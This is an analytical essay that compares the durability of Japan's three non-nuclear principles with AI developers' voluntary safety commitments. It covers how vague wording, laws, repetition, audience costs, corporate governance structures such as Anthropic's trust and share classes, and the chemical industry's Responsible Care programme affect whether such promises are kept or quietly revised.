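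Better checking alone makes less sense for the port calls. By 1981 most of the public disbelieved the government's denials, but the ships remained just as useful to the alliance. Similarly, a developer that skips a safety test keeps the time it saved even if someone later finds out. For promises like these, better checking has to come with a loss for whoever breaks the promise.

### Do the important words have a definition?

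A breach of a vague promise is harder to prove. The vagueness also lets the promiser reinterpret the wording, which is easier than openly revising it.

The Japanese and US governments read "introduction" differently, and neither the 1971 resolution nor the public treaty notes settled its meaning. The White House AI commitment to "protecting children" is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues point out that it could mean stopping people from generating abusive images or monitoring how young children use language models. A company could do one, ignore the other and say it had kept its word.

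American and Japanese officials each had a fairly clear meaning of "introduction" in mind, and the dispute was about which one applied. Phrases such as "protecting children" or "empowering trust and safety teams" are vague in a different way. They have no settled meaning for anyone, so even a company that wanted to comply would not know how much was enough. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it.

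Precise wording can also make a promise less likely to last. Anthropic's early policy was precise enough that the company noticed when its tests and thresholds stopped working, and it rewrote them. If the House of Representatives had defined "introduction" to include port calls by nuclear-armed ships, the government would probably have had to choose much earlier between keeping the resolution and admitting the ships. A clear definition makes a promise easier to enforce, but a vague promise may last longer because whoever made it has less reason to change it.

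### Does a law require the same conduct?

In 2026, the Japanese principles still differed in their legal backing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported the principles against possessing and developing nuclear weapons but remained ambiguous about the three principles as a whole. In Nagasaki she also stressed Japan's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to a transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. Those obligations do not cover the third principle, which her government is reconsidering.

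The closest AI example is the EU's AI Act. Its duties remain when a developer deletes a promise, so the developer gains less from deleting it. In the model, SB 53 works differently because it raises *L* but hardly affects *R*.

Suppose a law like SB 53 tripled *L* from 100 to 300. The promiser with a gain of 10 and a 5% chance of detection would now lose 5 on average from a silent breach, so it would keep its promise. But the promiser with a gain of 60 would still revise openly, for a net gain of 30. SB 53 may therefore make developers more honest about their frameworks without making the frameworks last longer. A law has to require the conduct itself to prevent the revision as well.

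The Japanese comparison probably exaggerates what law can do. Parliament had passed the Atomic Energy Basic Law twelve years before Eisaku Sato announced the principles, so he was partly promising to do what the law already required. The third principle, which barred nuclear weapons from entering Japan, had no such law behind it, but it was also harder to keep because the United States had more reason to bring nuclear-armed ships into port than Japan had to build a bomb.

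### Does regular repetition expose a change of wording?

In Hiroshima in August 2025, Shigeru Ishiba told reporters that the government "firmly maintains" the principles and had "no plans to review them", according to Kyodo News as quoted by New Kerala, an Indian news site. Such answers were so routine that when Takaichi refused to give one in parliament that November, The Japan Times (2025) treated the refusal as news.

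By August 2026, critics were scrutinizing Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks on the principles down to a single word. The Asia Business Daily's *Takaichi Faces Controversy Over Remarks on 'Three Non-Nuclear Principles' in Nagasaki* (2026) explains that her predecessors had said "while adhering to" the principles, whereas she said only "adhering to". Comments from a source close to her suggested that she chose the wording deliberately, according to a Mainichi Shimbun report cited in Xinhua's *Japanese PM's remarks on non-nuclear principles in Hiroshima criticized as ambiguous* (2026).

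Not everyone thought Takaichi had departed from the government's long-standing position. Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the opposition Democratic Party for the People, thought she had simply repeated it. When a pledge is repeated, listeners can compare a new statement with earlier ones, but they can still disagree about what the difference means.

The 2023 White House commitments have no such annual speech, so a company could stop following them without leaving out a sentence that listeners expect. President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the companies' commitments, as Wang and colleagues note. The public reports that the researchers recommend would give readers something to compare, but the companies would write them and could choose when to publish them. Japan's prime minister, by contrast, speaks in Hiroshima on a fixed date, with atomic bomb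 survivors in the audience.

Repetition also has a risk, because it raises *R* by making a change more conspicuous but doesn't help outsiders check conduct. In the case with a gain of 60 and a 50% chance of detection, raising *R* from 30 to 55 reduces the payoff from open revision to 5. A silent breach still yields 10, so the promiser would now prefer to lie. Japanese ministers repeated the third principle for decades while ships were breaking it. A yearly pledge from an AI developer could have the same effect if nobody could look inside the company.

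### Are weak promises just cheap promises?

The whole comparison may fail if governments and companies make non-binding promises only when keeping them is easy, because a good record of compliance would then not show that the promises restrained anyone.

Downs and colleagues explain the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that an orchestra that rehearses far less than one in a better-funded district makes no more mistakes, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched to easier music. States can likewise choose treaties they expect to keep. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, describes such "shallow" agreements as a way to keep violations rare, because states promise to do what they would have done anyway.

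Much of the evidence shows compliance, meaning that conduct matched the promise, but not effectiveness, which would require the promise to have changed the conduct. Shaffer and Pollack take this distinction from Raustiala's earlier work. AI companies would probably have reported their models' capabilities without any pledge. Similarly, Japan's decision not to build a bomb proves little about the strength of its parliament's resolution if its leaders already thought a bomb was a bad idea.

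But the objection leaves out another reason for making a weak promise, which is that breaking it may have few consequences. The third principle was hard to keep when Sato announced it, because turning away nuclear-armed ships would have put the alliance at risk. The government could make the promise because it did not expect to have to enforce it. A promise with no known violations may therefore be easy to keep or easy to break unnoticed, and only a check on conduct can show which.

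A promise can also become harder to keep after it is made, and whether it survives that change is a better test than the average compliance rate. Some promises failed when keeping them became harder, or when the promiser expected it to become harder. Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause is the clearest example.

Anthropic's limits on military use are evidence on the other side, because the company kept them even though it lost a Pentagon contract as a result. Defenders of soft law would add that non-binding promises can be more ambitious because the parties don't have to worry about enforcement. Anthropic's original promise to pause supports this claim, but the company later withdrew it, so it is unclear how much that ambition is worth.

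The objection weakens the compliance rates more than it weakens the comparison between features. Even if every promiser chose promises that looked easy, whether a breach would be visible would still affect what it did when circumstances changed. However, Japan and the AI companies did not assign these features at random. They may have accepted checks and precise wording mainly where they expected to comply, which would make both look more effective than they are.

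More demanding promises also need larger penalties. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. To support a 5% cut, each country has to threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods if the other cheats. Even a threat to end cooperation forever can support a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

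The exact figures depend on that model's assumptions, and no treaty partner can retaliate in the same way against an AI developer that breaks its own pledge. But the underlying problem is similar. Pausing for months while a competitor continues could cost a developer far more than publishing a report on time, yet the maximum fine for breaking either promise would be the same if both were in the framework the developer publishes under SB 53.

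## What depends on voters, parliaments and courts

No law penalizes a Japanese prime minister for abandoning the non-nuclear principles, but doing so risks losing votes or the support of party colleagues who fear for their own seats. Political scientists call this kind of loss an audience cost. AI developers have no electorate, so if audience costs kept Japan's principles in place, a company's pledge lacks an important source of support.

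### How well voters punish broken promises

Fearon (1994) gave the idea its standard form in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, which models a crisis as a political war of attrition. Each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down pays a political cost at home that grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who is bluffing would therefore want to back down early, so the other side can learn something about what a leader really wants when that leader stays in.

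Fearon wrote about threats, so applying the idea to promises of restraint is an inference. The logic seems to carry over, because the more publicly a leader has promised to keep nuclear weapons out, the more embarrassing it should be to let them in.

Later evidence is mixed. Michael Tomz ran survey experiments in 2007 in which people judged a president who threatened another country and then backed down. Trager recounts in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that the audience cost was larger if the president backed down after fighting had begun, but that displays of force before any fighting did not increase it. This is hard to reconcile with Fearon's model, in which leaders deliberately raise the audience cost as a crisis escalates.

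The historical evidence is weaker. Researchers who studied crises since 1945 found hardly any sign of audience costs. Leaders avoided threats that left them no way out, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether a leader had been consistent.

Both findings fit Japan. Sanae Takaichi's statement that the government maintains the principles "as a policy direction" leaves her room to change them. And if voters did punish a government for allowing nuclear weapons into the country, they might be objecting to the weapons more than to the broken promise. The years after 1981 suggest that inconsistency alone did the LDP little political harm, because it stayed in power even though most people disbelieved the government about the ships.

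An audience cost can deter leaders even if they never incur it. Ministers dropped the plan for an open revision in 1975 because they feared the reaction, so nobody knows how bad it would have been. Polls can't settle this either, since they measure what people think of the policy, not how they would vote if it changed.

Elections may not be necessary for audience costs, the penalties leaders face for backing down from a public commitment. Statistical work on international disputes has found that most autocracies generate these costs about as well as democracies do. This requires powerful people around the leader to have a reason to punish a retreat and a way to act together, and outsiders must be able to see that they might. A company is closer to this case than to Japan's, so having no voters may weaken its promises less than it first appears. An AI developer's promises would then depend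 partly on whether people around its leaders could act together against them.

### Customers, staff, investors and state officials

Customers can leave a company much faster than voters can replace a government, but they may prefer a less careful product. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, makes this point in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). She expects open-source Chinese models to answer almost anything a user asks, and wonders whether Anthropic and OpenAI will reconsider their guardrails as that competition grows. If they did, it would be because keeping their promises had lost them customers.

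Employees are better placed than outsiders to hold an AI developer to its pledges, because they can see things that outsiders can't and the company depends on researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. Google's employees helped to produce its 2018 pledge on weapons, although they could not stop the company from dropping it in 2025. Employees showed their power most clearly at OpenAI in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. But they were defending a chief executive against a board whose duty was to the organisation's mission. Many also owned a stake in the company, which gives employees a financial reason to dislike a long pause in development.

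Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in checking whether it follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the official who runs the policy. The board receives a summary of these reports every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

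These arrangements make it riskier for a company to break its pledge secretly, because several hundred people might notice. They do much less to stop the company from openly weakening the pledge. Once the board has approved a weaker rule, an employee who sees the company following it has no violation to report.

Investors have the most obvious power over an ordinary company, but they have little reason to use it to defend a costly safety promise. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale. The motto had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it, as ABC News recalls. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and by late November its shares were trading publicly, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The withdrawal evidently didn't prevent the sale, but this is weak evidence about investors'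 views because they had many other reasons to buy or stay away.

State attorneys general may be the best substitute for a parliament in holding AI developers to their pledges. Voters in California and Delaware elect theirs, which gives the public an indirect say over companies based or incorporated there. In October 2025 both attorneys general allowed OpenAI to restructure its business after it accepted conditions, including that its safety committee could halt a model's release. This gave them written terms to hold the company to, somewhat as Japan's House of Representatives has its 1971 resolution. But they had this leverage because OpenAI needed them not to object, and a developer that wants nothing from an attorney general has less reason to accept such terms.

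### Who can rewrite the promise, and who has to explain it

Takaichi's cabinet can change the National Security Strategy by itself, but it can't avoid questions about the change. Article 63 of Japan's constitution requires the prime minister and other ministers to appear when either house wants answers or explanations. The questioners include members of rival parties, whom the prime minister can't dismiss. Ministers gave the Diet false answers about nuclear-armed ships for decades, but those answers went on the record, where later politicians and historians could compare them with the documents.

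Japan's parliament can regularly summon ministers, but no equivalent body can regularly summon a company's directors. A legislature or court can demand their testimony, but usually only for a particular inquiry or case. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so control of the promise depends largely on who chooses the board.

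As Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it set out five classes of stock in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how those classes divide the votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
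| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No vote unless the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board |

According to the filing, holders of Class A shares, including the public, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a shareholder vote. Unless most of the founders agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' control ends once their holding company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days.

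This arrangement protects a safety promise from impatient shareholders, who can't replace the directors to get rid of it. But shareholders who wanted to save a promise couldn't replace the directors either. The founders can therefore be more or less careful than the market would like.

The trust is the part designed to restrain them. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their single share has no expiry date. They can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewer. In principle, they could respond to a broken promise by replacing most of the board, a much stronger remedy than any a Diet resolution provides.

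In practice the trustees' position is less secure. Before the share sale, the trust chose four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The agreement governing the trust was not public when the post was published.

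The trustees are also not in charge of safety. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. The four in office that October were a health charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the group looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees agree.

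One trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests the move was improper, but trustees who might later want a job at the company have less reason to confront it.

The trust can choose the company's leadership roughly as the House of Representatives can choose a government, but it lacks the House's power to question those leaders in public. The trustees also have no electorate, so nobody outside the company could vote them out if they accepted a weaker safety policy that most people opposed.

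The risk reports partly replace public questioning. GovAI notes that the reports let Anthropic state openly that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to continue. Critics could quote such an admission, as they can quote a minister's answer. But the company chooses which questions the reports address, and it can leave critics' follow-up questions unanswered.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance these interests. A person who owns no shares can't bring that case, even if a dangerous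 model might harm them.

The duty could still matter because it permits restraint, though it less clearly requires it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors felt legally obliged to accept Elon Musk's high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. A public benefit corporation's directors could weigh other considerations. In the same way, Anthropic's directors could defend a costly pause against a shareholder's lawsuit.

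### Restraint without a protector

Japan renounced nuclear weapons while the United States promised to defend it with American ones. As China and North Korea built nuclear arsenals, Japan had some protection without building its own. That protection made it easier to go without a bomb, but it also made port calls by American warships harder to refuse.

A developer that holds back has no such protector. If it delays an AI model for six months, a rival can take its customers and hire its researchers. The rival may also use its own AI models to speed up its next advance. In the model of keeping, breaking or rewriting a promise, competition increases *G*, the gain from doing what the promise rules out, and can make it worthwhile to rewrite a promise that once looked safe.

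The mere prospect of a race with careless rivals led Anthropic to drop its safety policy's unconditional promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped METR devise such policies in 2023, writes that they were originally meant partly as "forcing functions", which would make developers work urgently on safeguards because they could not train a more capable model without them. This works while a company expects to finish the safeguards in time. If it expects to miss the deadline and its rivals have made no similar promise, the rule creates pressure to change the policy.

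As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing, the company plans to use AI to build better AI, warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails, and supports slowing down only if the whole industry does. Some of this language is to be expected, since a prospectus has to warn investors about risks. Anthropic also says in its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its formal commitments don't cover.

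Anthropic also concedes in the policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided whether their safety arguments were good enough. It adds that countries should harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic has an interest in rules that bind its competitors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. British building employers had a similar interest in the Fair Wages Resolution, and their support helped to sustain it.

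### What happened when chemical companies made pledges

The chemical industry offers better evidence about competing companies than Japan can. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents caused by one company's carelessness also hurt companies that had been careful.

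In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. It told companies to reduce pollution, for example, but let them decide how and by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year. The association had expelled nobody for failing to comply, and a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The AI safety frameworks are much the same when they let a developer choose its own thresholds and judge its own compliance.

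King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme led its members to pollute less. Some scholars thought that peer pressure, new values and shared expertise could change companies without formal penalties, so members should improve faster than non-members. Others expected companies to join for the good name and then do little, so members should improve more slowly.

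The researchers used data on toxic emissions that factories reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some are far more dangerous per pound than others. Each chemical's weight was the inverse of the smallest spill a company had to report. That threshold was one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest.

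They then estimated what each facility would normally emit, given its size *s*, as

*E\** = *α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*²

with separate coefficients for each branch of the industry in each year. The gap between actual and expected emissions showed how dirty a facility was for its size and type. A company improved in relative terms if its average gap, weighted by the size of its facilities, shrank from one year to the next.

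Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same branches. In the main analysis, they also improved more slowly than non-members, by a statistically significant margin. A stricter method, which compared each company with itself over time, found no significant effect in either direction, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement; it is much less certain whether membership slowed it.

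Emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry over the period, so it would have been misleading for an association to credit the programme with its members' real progress. After 1990 members kept improving at about their old rate, while non-members improved faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public attention to companies outside it.

The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. The models also explained little of the variation between companies, and emissions don't measure workplace accidents. But the result is a warning about the AI pledges, because a company can gain respectability by signing without changing much. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" because a shared code makes companies look alike and hides the poor performers.

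Researchers could detect the voluntary program's shortcomings only because federal law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined. AI has no comparable public record of how often each developer's models cause or nearly cause harm. Without one, a similar study of the White House accord would have to rely mostly on what the signatories chose to disclose.

### Outside audits and a regulator in the background

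King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies formed to improve safety. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful and called the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then inspect the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

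Outside enforcement alone doesn't explain the nuclear body's success. The body also dealt with fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a plant that stopped for safety work was less likely to lose customers to a careless competitor. Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete intensely.

Responding to the research in 2002, a chemical industry representative said that the industry's association had replaced its old codes and now required a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King's later summary, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), says that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. Effective programmes also draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

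This supports outside audits, but it doesn't show that an audit works by itself, because programmes that accept auditors may also face stronger threats or attract companies that were already willing to improve. Under the White House accord, the auditor reports to the company's own board committee. A developer that fails the audit faces no regulator under the accord, although California or the European Commission might act under its own law.

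Lenox (2004) argues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company has a reason to let the others do the work. An accident with one AI developer's model could likewise bring strict rules for all developers. Each would therefore benefit if its rivals were careful, but has to pay for its own precautions.

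### Where a company is easier to hold

Company promises have some legal backing that Japan's principles never had. Courts do not enforce a Diet resolution, but they can hear claims that a company deceived its customers, and California can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its published framework. Eisaku Sato faced no comparable legal risk when his government told the Diet that it had no secret agreement about nuclear-armed ships. But these remedies mostly punish dishonesty, so a company that openly revises its promises can usually avoid them.

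A government can go further when it is the customer. British departments made fair wages a condition of their contracts, and an agency buying AI services could likewise require a developer to follow its own safety framework. If the contract specified the version in force at signing, the developer could later revise its public policy but would still have to provide the government with the old safeguards. This would cover only companies that wanted the work, and it would depend on the government wanting the safeguards. The Pentagon instead used its buying power to demand unrestricted use of Anthropic's model.

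Unlike a Japanese cabinet, which can't stop the next one from changing its policy, a company can also bind its future leaders by writing a rule into its charter and giving an outsider a veto. Anthropic did this to protect the trust, whose special share could not be turned into ordinary stock without the trust's consent before the share sale. But Anthropic entrenched only the rules on who chooses the directors, and those directors can still revise the safety rules.

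In these respects, the comparison still holds, though the enforcers differ. An attorney general can expose a developer's false statements, much as an opposition party in the Diet can expose a government's, and a contract can impose some of the obligations that a statute would. It also matters less than it seems that developers don't answer to voters, since Japanese voters did little about port calls by US ships carrying nuclear weapons.

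Two other differences weaken the analogy more seriously. The House of Representatives passed the 1971 resolution, so a cabinet that changes its policy can't edit the text, and members can demand an explanation. A developer can usually rewrite its own promise and decide how much to explain. Competition is the larger problem, because a court or an attorney general can penalize a developer for breaking a promise but can't make the promise easier to keep. That would require limits that also bind the developer's rivals, or some protection for a company that holds back, like the protection the United States gave Japan.
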